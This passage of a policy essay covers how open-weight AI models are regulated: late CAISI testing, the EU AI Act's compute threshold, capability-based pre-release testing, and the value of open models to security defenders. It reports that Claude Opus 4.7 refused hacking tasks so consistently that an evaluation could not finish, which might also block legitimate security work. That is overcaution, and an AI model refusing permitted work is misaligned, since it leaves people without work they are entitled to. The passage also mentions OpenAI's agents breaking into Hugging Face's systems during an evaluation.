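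Even without the exemption, a review limited to state-of-the-art models would miss a model that matched last spring's most dangerous closed model if closed models had improved since then. CAISI does test leading Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.3 in September, but it published its report on that model almost three weeks after the weights were released. A report published after release can warn defenders but can't stop anyone from downloading the model.

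The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has lighter rules for some open-weight models. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply most of the technical documentation required of other developers. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", and must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as closed developers of such models must.

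The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a measure only loosely related to danger. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models can stay below the threshold, though the European Commission may also designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons. According to The Next Web, the Stanford researcher Graham Webster told TechCrunch that China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

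Some leaders of closed laboratories favour rules based on capability. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Amodei wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but suggested testing all powerful models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body to test frontier models for up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later perhaps by law, as Clark describes. For open-weight models, the last chance to act is before release. Testing every sufficiently capable model at that point also fits the evidence better than a rule based on the lag, because it does not require knowing how many months separate open and closed models.

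Supporters of open weights object that restrictions would mean losing large benefits. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that openness makes technology safer and drives economic growth. Mozilla gives examples of users whom closed companies are unlikely to serve, such as a broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose crop disease on a phone without a signal. AISI, which warns about the risks, also uses open-weight models for some of its safety research.

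Defenders also need capable models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its test, and it may also refuse security teams doing legitimate work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models with the strongest hacking abilities to organisations that register. But Z.ai argued, according to Baptista and Chen, that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

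Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Those advantages help a company like Mozilla, which can fix hundreds of bugs in a month and send the fixes to its users automatically. They help a hospital much less, because it may have to wait months for a supplier to update its equipment.
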